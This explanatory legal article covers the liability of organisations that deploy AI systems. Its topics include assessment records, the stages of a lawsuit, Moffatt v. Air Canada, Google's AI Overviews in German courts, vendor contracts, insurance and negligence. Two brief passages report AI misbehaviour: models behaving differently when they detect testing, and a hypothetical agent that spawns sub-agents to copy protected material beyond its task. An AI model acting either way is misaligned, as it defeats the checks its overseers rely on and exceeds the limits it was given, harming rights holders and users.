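# Legal liability of organisations that deploy AI systems, and how safety and harm assessments affect it

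## Deployers, assessment records and how a claim proceeds

An organisation that uses an AI system can face lawsuits, fines and court orders when the system treats people unfairly or injures them. The United States has no general federal statute on this kind of liability. Plaintiffs and regulators rely mostly on law that predates AI: negligence (failing to take the care a reasonable organisation would have taken), product liability, discrimination law, contract and consumer protection. Yu and Hutson (*Visible to the Court*, 2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions involving AI and found that judges relied mainly on these doctrines. A few states and the European Union have added rules specific to AI.

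Many of these claims depend on what the organisation knew about its system and what it did with that knowledge. The best evidence of this is often in the organisation's own files. An organisation that examines a system for harm therefore creates evidence that may later help it or the people suing it.

### Deployers and vendors

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities, whether it built or bought the system. A vendor is the company that develops or supplies the system; statutes usually call it the developer or provider.

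When a retailer buys a tool that scores job applications, the retailer is the deployer and the software company is the vendor. A rejected applicant has dealt only with the retailer, although the vendor probably knows far more about how the score works. Applicants sometimes sue the vendor instead. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff alleges that Workday's hiring system, which many employers use, is biased against candidates over 40.

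An insurer that uses a model to decide claims is a deployer even if its own staff built the model. Having a person make the final decision does not necessarily change this, though insurers often cite it in their defence. UnitedHealth has done so for nH Predict, a model that bears on whether patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, receive care after a hospital stay. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a deployer is anyone doing business in the state who uses automated technology to "materially influence" an important decision about a person. A score or ranking can do that even when an employee makes the final decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*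 (2026).

A company that builds a chatbot and runs it for its own customers is both vendor and deployer in the ordinary sense, but statutes can classify it differently. Colorado's definition of a developer excludes a company that builds a tool for internal purposes and does not offer it to others for important decisions. Its definition of the technology it covers also excludes a chatbot that only answers questions, as long as nobody intends it for such decisions and a use policy forbids using it for them. The company could still face a negligence or consumer protection claim over what the chatbot told someone. Connecticut has a simpler test for employers, who become deployers when they put a decision tool "into use", according to a summary by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes providers from deployers.

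### The kinds of assessment record

An assessment record is any document or data produced by examining a system for harm. The main kinds differ in who creates them and when in the system's life.

| Record | Who usually writes it | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor documentation | The vendor | Before sale and at major updates | Intended uses, known limitations, kinds of training data, instructions for monitoring |
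| Test report | The deployer's technical staff, the vendor or a consultant | Before launch and after changes | System version, sample used, error rates, recommended fixes |
| Bias audit | An outside auditor or internal analysts | Before launch, then often yearly | Outcomes compared across groups such as race, sex or age |
| Red-team report | Testers who try to make the system fail | Before launch or a major release | Attacks tried, harmful outputs obtained, how serious they were |
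| Impact assessment | Compliance staff with the business unit | Before launch, with later reviews | Whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it |
| Monitoring data | Software, with summaries by staff | Throughout use | Inputs, outputs, versions, cases where a person overrode the system |
| Incident log | Operations, safety or customer service staff | After a complaint or failure | What happened, who suffered harm, the cause and the response |

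Records from before launch can conflict with records from live use. A test report describes one version on one sample. Vendors update and retire models, so the tested version may no longer be in use by the time anyone sues. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, treat logs from live use as the primary source on how a system behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that pre-release testing of general-purpose models, which many chatbots use, has become less reliable, partly because the models more often distinguish a test from real use. A clean test report is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such a model than for a simple scoring formula.

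Version numbers and change histories link a test of an AI system to the decision in dispute. Colorado's new law lists both among the records that a deployer may need to keep for at least three years after a decision.

### One test report, two uses

A hypothetical parcel company has bought a tool to screen warehouse applicants. On 3 March, one of its analysts runs the tool on 2,000 old applications. The tool advances 480 of the 1,200 applicants under 40 (40 per cent) and 200 of the 800 applicants aged 40 or over (25 per cent). The analyst writes a one-page report that gives these figures, says graduation year seems to drive the gap, and recommends removing that field and testing again. The company launches the tool on 1 April.

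The company's lawyers would want a jury to see this page because it shows that the company looked for a problem before using the tool on real applicants, and found a likely cause. Lawyers for a rejected applicant aged 52 would also want the jury to see it, because it proves that the company knew about the gap from 3 March.

Which use of the page is more persuasive depends on what the company did in the four weeks before launch. If it removed the field and a second test on 20 March gave rates of 39 and 36 per cent, the page is the first entry in a record showing that it took care. If it launched the tool unchanged, the page shows when it knew of the problem, and may help the applicant to seek punitive damages, which punish malicious or reckless conduct. If it asked the vendor for a fix, learned that none would come before July, and launched anyway with a recruiter checking every rejection,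 both sides could argue in good faith about whether that was reasonable.

Plaintiffs have based cases on a company's failure to act on a risk it knew about. Yu and Hutson describe litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers in which the company's model had flagged a ride as high-risk, but Uber neither reassigned the driver nor warned the passenger.

### The stages of a lawsuit

A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and asks for relief: money, an order to do or stop something, or a declaration of the parties' rights. When the applicant in the invented case files her complaint, she has not seen the test report and may have little more than a rejection e-mail that arrived minutes after she applied.

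In federal court the company generally has 21 days to answer. It can first file a motion to dismiss. The U.S. Courts' guide to civil cases lists the usual grounds: the court lacks authority over the case, the plaintiff delivered the papers improperly, the law recognises no such claim, or the plaintiff cannot show an injury of her own connected to the dispute. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, without weighing evidence, and decides whether they would amount to a plausible legal claim. The company may also invoke a contract that sends disputes to private arbitration, which takes the case out of court before anyone has examined the system.

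If the claim survives, discovery usually follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents and data, and witnesses answer questions under oath. The applicant now asks for the test report, and the company must produce it unless it has a ground for withholding it, such as attorney-client privilege, which protects confential communications made to obtain legal advice. Cen and colleagues note that plaintiffs often need details about a system to justify their request for access, but only the company has those details. They also observe that when courts did order disclosure and clear flaws emerged, settlements often followed. They studied a selected set of disputes, including criminal cases over DNA software, so their work is better evidence of how cases stall than of how often they do.

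Where many people have the same complaint, a few of them may ask to sue on behalf of everyone in a class action. The judge must first certify the class, which requires questions common to every member. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that leaving decisions to individual managers' discretion does not by itself create a common question. State Farm has relied on that ruling against Black homeowners who allege that it gave their claims extra scrutiny. The company acknowledged using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools to route claims and help identify possible fraud, but argued that employees handled each claim individually. In the parcel company's case, a report on one tool that scored every applicant would help the applicant answer such an argument.

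After discovery, either side may seek summary judgment, which means asking the judge to decide the case without a trial because no factual dispute requires one. If the parties disagree about whether the recruiter's checks worked, the judge should leave that question for trial. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, and their verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree to accept a non-unanimous one.

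The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so she must persuade the jury that each part of her claim is more likely true than not. This standard is called the preponderance of the evidence. In a negligence case, she must prove that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. The company generally has to prove any separate defence it raises. Part of the burden shifts in disparate impact claims, which allege that a neutral practice discriminates through its unequal effect and need no proof of intent. Once the plaintiff has proved the unequal effect, the employer must justify the practice.

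A winning plaintiff can recover compensatory damages for her losses and, where the law allows them, punitive damages. The court may also order the company to change or stop using the tool. But according to the U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement. The parties can settle even while the jury is deliberating.

### Regulators and state attorneys general

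A private plaintiff sues over her own injury and normally gets the defendant's documents only after filing. A regulator or state attorney general acts for the public, can often demand documents during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit, and may seek civil penalties as well as repayment to consumers. Some statutes leave enforcement to officials alone. For example, only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new disclosure duties, and a company usually has 60 days after notice to correct a violation. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that deployers can still be liable under the state's discrimination laws for decisions an AI system influenced.

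Government officials and private plaintiffs may sue the same company at the same time. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI that shared counsel and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analysed them alongside five new private complaints. Individuals still bring far more of the cases that reach a written federal opinion than governments do. Excluding disputes about AI use in court proceedings, Yu and Hutson counted 150 such cases with individual plaintiffs and 21 with government plaintiffs.

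Plaintiffs in most European countries can obtain less evidence, because there is no broad exchange of documents and courts usually order the other side to produce only items that the plaintiff can identify. Judges rather than juries decide the facts, and the loser usually pays at least part of the winner's legal costs.

### Allegations, rulings, verdicts and settlements

News coverage often runs together events with very different legal weight. Most AI cases so far have produced only allegations or preliminary rulings.

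An allegation is one side's account, which no court has tested. The October complaints against OpenAI are allegations, even though state governments made them.

A preliminary ruling decides whether or how a case may continue. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs won one when the court let their contract claims proceed. They argued that the insurer's policies promised decisions by physicians and that the model had in effect replaced the physicians. The ruling did not establish that this happened, or that the roughly 90 per cent error rate Cen and colleagues repeat from public reporting is accurate. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. A company that loses this defence is still liable only if the plaintiff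 proves her claim. The same caution applies to the statement in Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law*, a litigator's overview, that responsibility has "consistently run toward the deploying entity". The overview also calls the case law sparse.

A verdict is a jury's finding after both sides have presented evidence. The judge then enters a judgment that binds the parties, and the loser can appeal it. Other courts need not follow a jury's verdict, but an appeal court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it.

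A settlement is an agreement to end the dispute, usually without an admission of fault. Parties may settle because of a damaging document, but they may equally want to avoid publicity or the cost of a trial. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* reports a settlement in principle, on undisclosed terms, in one leading wrongful-death case against a generative AI company. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from that settlement about what the company owed its users.

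The best dated count of cases comes from Yu and Hutson, whose search ran to 25 April 2026. Of their 559 federal opinions, 217 concerned only the use of AI in court proceedings, such as lawyers or litigants filing AI-written documents. Another 135 were about intellectual property. Only 38 dealt mainly with negligence and other harmful conduct, and 22 with discrimination. Of the opinions in those two groups, 26 came from cases in which people affected by a system sued the organisation using it. Yu and Hutson had an AI model classify most of the opinions and checked samples by hand. They searched for particular terms, so they would have missed opinions that used only the word "algorithm". The count excludes state courts, and one lawsuit can produce several opinions or none.

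Published opinions also lag behind filings. Robert Brauneis, who founded a George Washington University database that follows AI cases from the complaint onward, estimated that anyone waiting for a published decision might be a year or two behind (GW Today, *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI*, 2023). *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the consulting firm J.S. Held has counted 468 disputes, of which 115 began in the first nine months of 2026. Ocean Tomo, a part of the same firm, had counted 84 new suits in all of 2025 and 62 in 2024. J.S. Held's total shows that AI litigation is growing, but copyright and training-data disputes remain prominent in it, so it does not show how much of the growth affects deployers.

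## Who pays when a system causes harm: deployer, vendor or insurer

A deployer that loses a lawsuit may not have to bear the whole loss. Its contract may let it recover money from the vendor, a statute may divide the award between them, and an insurer may pay some of the rest. The question of who pays arises only once someone is liable, and some companies have argued that they were not liable because the harmful words or decision came from the AI system.

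### "The AI did it" as a defence

The best-known case on this argument is a small claim about an air fare. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full price and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

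In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled in Moffatt's favour. The airline had argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", a phrase that later commentators have often attributed to the airline. He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

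Negligent misrepresentation also requires a lack of reasonable care. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one page of a site against another. The airline had not even said what kind of chatbot it used. A record of someone checking the chatbot's answers against the fare rules would at least have let it argue that it had taken reasonable care. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

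No court has to follow the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Moffatt appeared alone and an employee represented the airline, so neither side had a lawyer arguing the point. Sookman (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools.

California has enacted a similar rule by statute, Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. If a clinic's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, the clinic cannot argue that the chatbot acted alone. It can still argue that earlier treatment would have made no difference, that no reasonable clinic would have foreseen such an answer, or that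 the vendor was more at fault. The patient still has to prove a claim under existing law, such as breach of the general duty of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of the bill. Colorado and Connecticut have enacted similar rules.

### Google's AI Overviews in the German courts

In Germany, Google argued instead that the disputed words were other people's. The case concerned its AI Overviews, which are generated summaries shown with search results. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publishing house's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced overviews that began with "Yes". The overviews described subscription traps, frequent name changes and demands for money that customers had already paid. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

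The publisher complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address the publisher had used. It received the complaint again through its online form and on 24 February asked for more information.

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich regional court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. German law distinguishes between those who directly cause an infringement and those who only contribute to it. Search engines have usually counted as contributors, who become liable only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The court declined to extend that treatment to a summary that answered the question in its own words and contained claims found on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Earlier courts had also spared search engines from checking content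 because people could not use the web without them, but people can find pages without an overview.

Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the fact that a statement can be disproved does not normally excuse whoever made it. It compared users of the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page.

The ruling is an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages. This kind of claim does not require fault, so evidence of careful testing would not have defeated it. The judges suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint. They did not have to decide the point, because Google had received a complaint and still had not compared the overview with its sources.

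Google said that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026) and that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Appeals over interim injunctions in Germany end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice, the country's top civil court, is more likely to reach the question through another case. Vetrugno (*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026) points to a ruling of 12 May by the higher regional court in Hamm, which imposed a similar duty under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. Vetrugno sees German courts converging, counting earlier decisions in Frankfurt and Hamburg.

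Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached the opposite result. In LG Berlin II (2026), it rejected a perfume company's trade mark and unfair competition claims against a search engine operator over AI-generated content about imitation fragrances. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court thought that users understand such text as a summary of other people's pages, and that the operator supplies only the technical framework. Grünecker, a law firm, prefers this view and warns that the Munich approach could lead operators to suppress too much. Both rulings could stand because the courts applied different law to different wrongs, but their accounts of what a user sees are hard to reconcile.

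The Munich court's reasoning does not fully support Vetrugno's conclusion that any company that places a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for its output. A retailer that puts a vendor's chatbot on its site chooses to offer it but cannot change the underlying model, so the court's point about control over algorithms applies only weakly. *Moffatt* is more applicable to the retailer because Rivers relied on the company's responsibility for its own website.

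### Whether an AI system is the deployer's agent

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI software as an agent, which Rivers and the Munich judges did not do in reaching their results. In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, and contracts signed within the agent's authority bind the principal. An employer is also liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised with care. Schneier reasons that a company would be liable for errors by writers it hired and bound by contracts its human agent signed, so letting it escape both by using software would by itself give it a reason to replace people.

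The incentive argument is a strong reason to hold the deployer liable, but it does not show that agency law is the right way to do so. American agency law requires an agent to consent to act for the principal and to owe duties in return. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of that law which courts often follow, describes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and a company is already responsible for how it uses its instruments.

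Treating an AI system as the deployer's agent could weaken some claims, because principals can dispute liability for acts outside an agent's authority, and employers for acts outside the job. A deployer might then argue that a chatbot exceeded its authority by promising a refund, which is a version of the "AI did it" defence. The customer would often win by replying that the company had presented the chatbot as able to speak for it, but treating the chatbot as the company's instrument avoids the argument.

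Comparing an AI system to an employee is also difficult in negligence cases. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence only if the employee was careless, and courts have no settled standard of care for software. A court would have to choose a benchmark, perhaps a trained human or the best competing product, before deciding whether a chatbot that answers 2 per cent of questions wrongly is careless. If it found the chatbot careless, the deployer's own testing would be no defence, just as careful hiring does not excuse an employer. Supporters may welcome that because the company that profits from the system would pay for its errors, but critics can fairly call it strict liability in effect. The analogy works best for promises and contracts, where the customer's reasonable belief matters more than anyone's carelessness.

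A vendor can also be liable as the deployer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

### Warranties, caps and indemnities

The contract between the deployer and the vendor usually decides which of them bears the loss. In a warranty, the vendor promises, for example, that the system meets a stated accuracy or complies with the law. Business Law Today (2024), in a model addendum for AI purchases, explains that warranties give the buyer a remedy if the system does not perform as promised. The buyer has to prove the shortfall, and its own test report may be the best proof. The report's date also matters, because a buyer that found the defect before launch and went ahead anyway will have trouble blaming the vendor for all the resulting losses.

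An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, typically from third-party lawsuits, and often the cost of defending them. Vendors are used to giving indemnities for intellectual property claims. An article in the National Law Review advises customers to seek one for biased or inaccurate output too, but notes that vendors may refuse. It suggests customers could then bargain for duties to detect bias or keep a person involved in decisions.

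Liability caps limit how much the deployer can recover under either promise. Common Paper, which sells contract software, reports that 99 per cent of agreements for subscription software cap liability at a multiple of the fees, and 96 per cent set the cap equal to the fees. If the parcel company from the earlier example pays $60,000 for its screening tool and such a cap applies, it can recover at most $60,000, however much it owes the applicants. Some contracts exempt certain indemnities from the cap.

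Common Paper's data cover software in general. Published figures for AI vendors alone differ on how high their caps are, so they are a poor basis for comparison. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, observes that AI vendors often write terms on caps and indemnities in their own favour, which is at least consistent with the general pattern.

### Leaving the final judgment with the user

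A vendor can also use its contract to avoid owing a duty at all. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to an Alabama clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran tests and sent the data to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal. According to the opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, published on FindLaw, the report rated Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died of an inherited heart condition less than three weeks later.

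His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and two doctors. HeartWise argued that only the clinic and the doctors owed the duty she was trying to impose on it. The trial judge ruled for every defendant, but the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that judgment. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that the court accepted HeartWise's position on the negligence claim against it. The licence made clear that the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so HeartWise owed no duty of care on those matters. The clinic and its doctors acknowledged on appeal that they had never asked for judgment on the medical negligence claims against them.

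The software applied fixed protocols rather than modern AI, and the ruling binds only Alabama courts. But vendors of clinical AI can easily copy the clause. A hospital that accepts it without giving staff the time and information to question the output takes on a risk it cannot control.

HeartWise's marketing claimed more for the programme than its licence did. In court, HeartWise called the programme a screening tool, not a diagnostic one, but its brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Under Colorado's new law, a court dividing responsibility for discrimination would have to consider a vendor's advertising as well as its contract.

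### Colorado's rules on fault and indemnities

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 will override some private agreements once it takes effect. Its liability section covers claims under state discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. It does not cover ordinary negligence or misrepresentation claims.

In a covered case, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer. Under the section, the developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Because the list uses "or", a sales brochure may bring a use within it even if the contract does not mention that use. The deployer remains liable for its own acts and omissions, including unintended uses where the developer has met its duty to supply documentation.

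The section's heading includes the words "no joint and several liability". Joint and several liability lets a plaintiff collect the entire award from any one of several defendants, who must then recover the others' shares from them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) states that the law "rules out" such liability, which goes further than the text. The operative sentence provides only that the section does not create it, "except to the extent permitted under existing law". Colorado's general rule already makes most defendants in injury cases pay only their own share, but it is less certain how courts will apply that rule to discrimination awards.

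The Act also voids any contract term that would make a vendor or deployer cover damages for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. A contract can still indemnify a developer for uses it never intended, provided that the developer supplied the required documentation. Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* similarly already voids construction contracts that make one firm cover another's negligence, on the reasoning that firms responsible for their own actions will make workplaces safer.

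It is less clear whether the ban covers liability caps. The ban applies to terms that have "the effect of" holding a party harmless, and capping a vendor's $300,000 share at $60,000 could have roughly that effect. But the Act also preserves other commercial terms between businesses, so courts will have to decide which provision governs caps.

### Dividing a $1 million award

Suppose the parcel company uses its screening tool in Colorado in 2027, and a group of rejected applicants wins $1 million under state discrimination law. The court assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the company and 30 per cent to the vendor. If each pays only its own share, the company owes $700,000 and the vendor $300,000. These percentages are invented, as are those below, which show how the evidence could change the result.

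| What the evidence shows | Company pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, with fault on both sides (70 to 30) | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Intended use; the company tested, reported the gap and added checks, but the vendor did nothing (40 to 60) | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Intended use; the company found the gap and launched unchanged (90 to 10) | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| A use that the vendor never intended, documented or advertised | $1,000,000 | $0 |

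The first and last rows differ by $300,000, and that difference may depend on a few pages of documentation. If the manual describes the tool as an aid for ranking office staff, the vendor will argue that screening warehouse workers was an unintended use. An e-mail from the vendor's salesperson recommending the tool for warehouses could defeat that argument. The company therefore has good reason to keep the brochure, configuration settings and sales correspondence along with the contract.

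Testing matters in the middle rows, where the company's share depends on how it responded to the analyst's report of 3 March. Without a test, the company could say little about what it did to prevent the harm, and the vendor would argue that the company never checked the system. Colorado's new law, which has not yet taken effect, dropped the earlier requirement for impact assessments, but Goodwin reasonably expects its fault rules to push both sides towards testing and clearer definitions of intended use.

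If existing law let the applicants collect the full $1 million from the company, the company would pay it and then seek $300,000 from the vendor. An enforceable $60,000 cap on the vendor's liability would leave the company $240,000 short, and a bankrupt vendor might pay nothing.

### Insurance

An insurer may cover part of what the deployer still owes. Colorado's Act does not affect insurance claims, so a deployer that can no longer make its vendor pay for the deployer's own discrimination may still be able to insure against it. Such cover has limits, such as Colorado's ban on insuring punitive damages.

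The type of harm determines which insurance policy applies. Employment practices insurance usually covers discrimination claims by employees and often those by applicants, so the parcel company would turn to that policy first. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in advice or services, and clinics have malpractice policies. General liability insurance covers bodily injury. The standard US form also covers defamation, which is the closest match to the Munich publisher's complaint. Many older policies do not mention AI, so the parties have to argue over how the general wording applies.

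Since 2025, insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. The US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A tool that only scores applicants may fall outside a generative AI exclusion but would probably fall within Berkley's.

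Companies can also buy specialist cover. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that can pay when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Under such a policy, whether the policyholder has a claim depends on how the system's performance compares with the test report.

An insurer may ask a company applying for cover where it uses AI, whether people review the AI's decisions, whether it tests for bias before launch and after updates, what the tests found, and which losses the vendor has agreed to cover. If an answer is untrue and material, meaning that it affected the insurer's decision to offer cover or the price, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy and treat it as if it had never existed. States differ on whether the insurer must also prove that the company intended to deceive it.

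Cyber insurance is a close parallel. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that, when applying for cover, the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The parties agreed to rescind the policy, so the court never ruled on the allegation.

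The parcel company could face the same problem if it told an insurer in May that it knew of no bias in its hiring tools. The applicants' lawyers might obtain the 3 March report in discovery a year later, and the insurer could use the report to contest the policy while the lawsuit was still running. If the company had disclosed the report, the insurer might have charged more or excluded the tool. But the company would either have known before launch that it was uninsured for that risk or have had cover that was much harder to cancel.

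## Negligence: what the deployer knew, should have known and did about it

A person injured by an AI system will often sue in negligence, whatever other claims she adds. Negligence appeals to plaintiffs because it is flexible, familiar to judges and available in almost any court (Och, 2026, *Negligence & AI*). The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. State law governs most negligence claims in the United States, and the details differ between states, but these elements are much the same throughout the country.

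An invented case shows where assessment records matter. A pharmacy chain licenses a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can also take ibuprofen for back pain. The combination can cause serious bleeding, but the chatbot gives him the usual ibuprofen dose without mentioning the danger. Four days later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

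### The four elements

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law for this rule. A pharmacy that invites customers to ask about medicines would struggle to deny that it owes them this duty. Duty is harder to establish when the injured person never dealt with the deployer, or when several companies shared control of the system. Contract terms can also matter, as they did when HeartWise's licence left the final judgment to the clinic.

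The pharmacy's impact assessment is relevant to duty because it identifies the people the chatbot might harm. If it lists customers on blood thinners, the pharmacy can hardly argue that it had not considered them. Plaintiffs also allege narrower duties, and judges decide whether the law imposes them. Och mentions several, including duties to test for the specific use, to warn of known limitations and to provide human oversight.

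Breach means failing to take reasonable care. Most of the argument in an AI case is likely to be about breach, and most of the assessment records are relevant to it. They cover what the pharmacy tested, what it found, who read the results and what changed before launch.

To prove causation, the man must show that he would probably not have been injured if the pharmacy had taken care. Suppose he argues that it should have bought a filter that blocks dangerous answers. If the vendor's tests show that the filter stops 80 per cent of them, a jury could conclude that it would probably have stopped this one. If it stops only 30 per cent, he needs more evidence, such as an expert's test of his exact question on the same version of the chatbot with the filter on. The expert can run that test only if someone kept the conversation log and the version number.

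Och thinks causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs in AI cases, because outputs vary with the wording of a prompt, vendors retrain their models, and people often act between the output and the harm. The pharmacy might say that the man ignored the warning on the ibuprofen packet. In most states, a jury that agreed would reduce his damages by his share of the fault. Under this rule, called comparative fault, a large enough share defeats the claim in some states.

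Damage is easy to establish for a man with hospital bills but harder for many other people whom AI systems harm, because negligence law mainly compensates bodily injury and damage to property. Claims for purely financial loss or for distress alone face tighter limits, with exceptions such as the negligent misrepresentation claim that Moffatt won against Air Canada. The rejected warehouse applicant in the parcel company example has lost a chance of wages but has no physical injury, so she would rely on discrimination law. Incident logs can help prove damage when they record the same injury in other customers.

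### Actual and constructive knowledge

A careful company guards only against harm it can foresee, so negligence cases depend largely on knowledge. Actual knowledge is what people in the organisation knew. Constructive knowledge is what they would have known if they had taken reasonable care, and the law treats the organisation as if it had this knowledge.

For most purposes in negligence, it is enough that the deployer either knew of the danger or should have known of it. In the Los Angeles trial over Instagram and YouTube, jurors had to answer this question on the *Verdict Form* for Meta: did the company "know or should it reasonably have known" that Instagram was dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way? They answered yes, and did not have to say whether Meta actually knew.

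A risk can therefore be foreseeable even if the deployer chose not to test for it, because the deployer may learn of it from the vendor's documentation, customer complaints, earlier lawsuits or the news. According to Och, plaintiffs can point to widely recognised types of AI failure, such as bias, invented facts and excessive reliance by users, to prove that harm of the general type was foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the exact event. Any pharmacist could have told the pharmacy that a chatbot might miss a dangerous combination of medicines, and the pharmacy needed to foresee only that, not the specific question about ibuprofen and back pain.

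A deployer with no test records is in much the same position as the store in *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001). A shopper slipped on a puddle of milk there and could not prove how long it had been on the floor. A former manager testified that employees usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes, but the store kept no inspection records and the milk might have been there for two hours. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could infer from the lack of a timely inspection that a careful store would have found the puddle. The deployer likewise cannot show that it looked for the problem, and a jury may infer that testing would have revealed it.

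Even with that inference, the plaintiff needs to persuade the jury that a reasonable test would have found the fault, and rare faults are easy to miss. If a chatbot gives 3 dangerous answers in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations will contain no dangerous answer about 74 per cent of the time. The pharmacy could argue that such a test would probably have missed the fault. The man's expert would reply that instead of sampling at random, a competent tester starts with the combinations that pharmacists already worry about, and that warfarin with ibuprofen is one of the first.

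Writers disagree about how far an AI system's independence weakens foreseeability. Mukherjee and Chang warn that it can hide the link between what people chose and what the system did. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material, which neither the user nor the developer asked for. They propose that courts examine the system's own characteristics, such as its safety design, as evidence of whether the people behind it took care. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects plaintiffs to have less difficulty, because jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as a foreseeable result of weak safeguards. Monroy works for a trial consultancy and is predicting how jurors will react, not describing what the law requires. The independence argument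 seems strongest for agents that take many steps alone, and of little help to a deployer whose chatbot gives wrong answers to the questions it was bought to answer.

### How courts find the standard of care

No federal rule specifies how carefully a deployer must test a chatbot. Och predicts that courts will probably build a standard from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, internal policies, expert testimony and hindsight judgments about what the company could have done.

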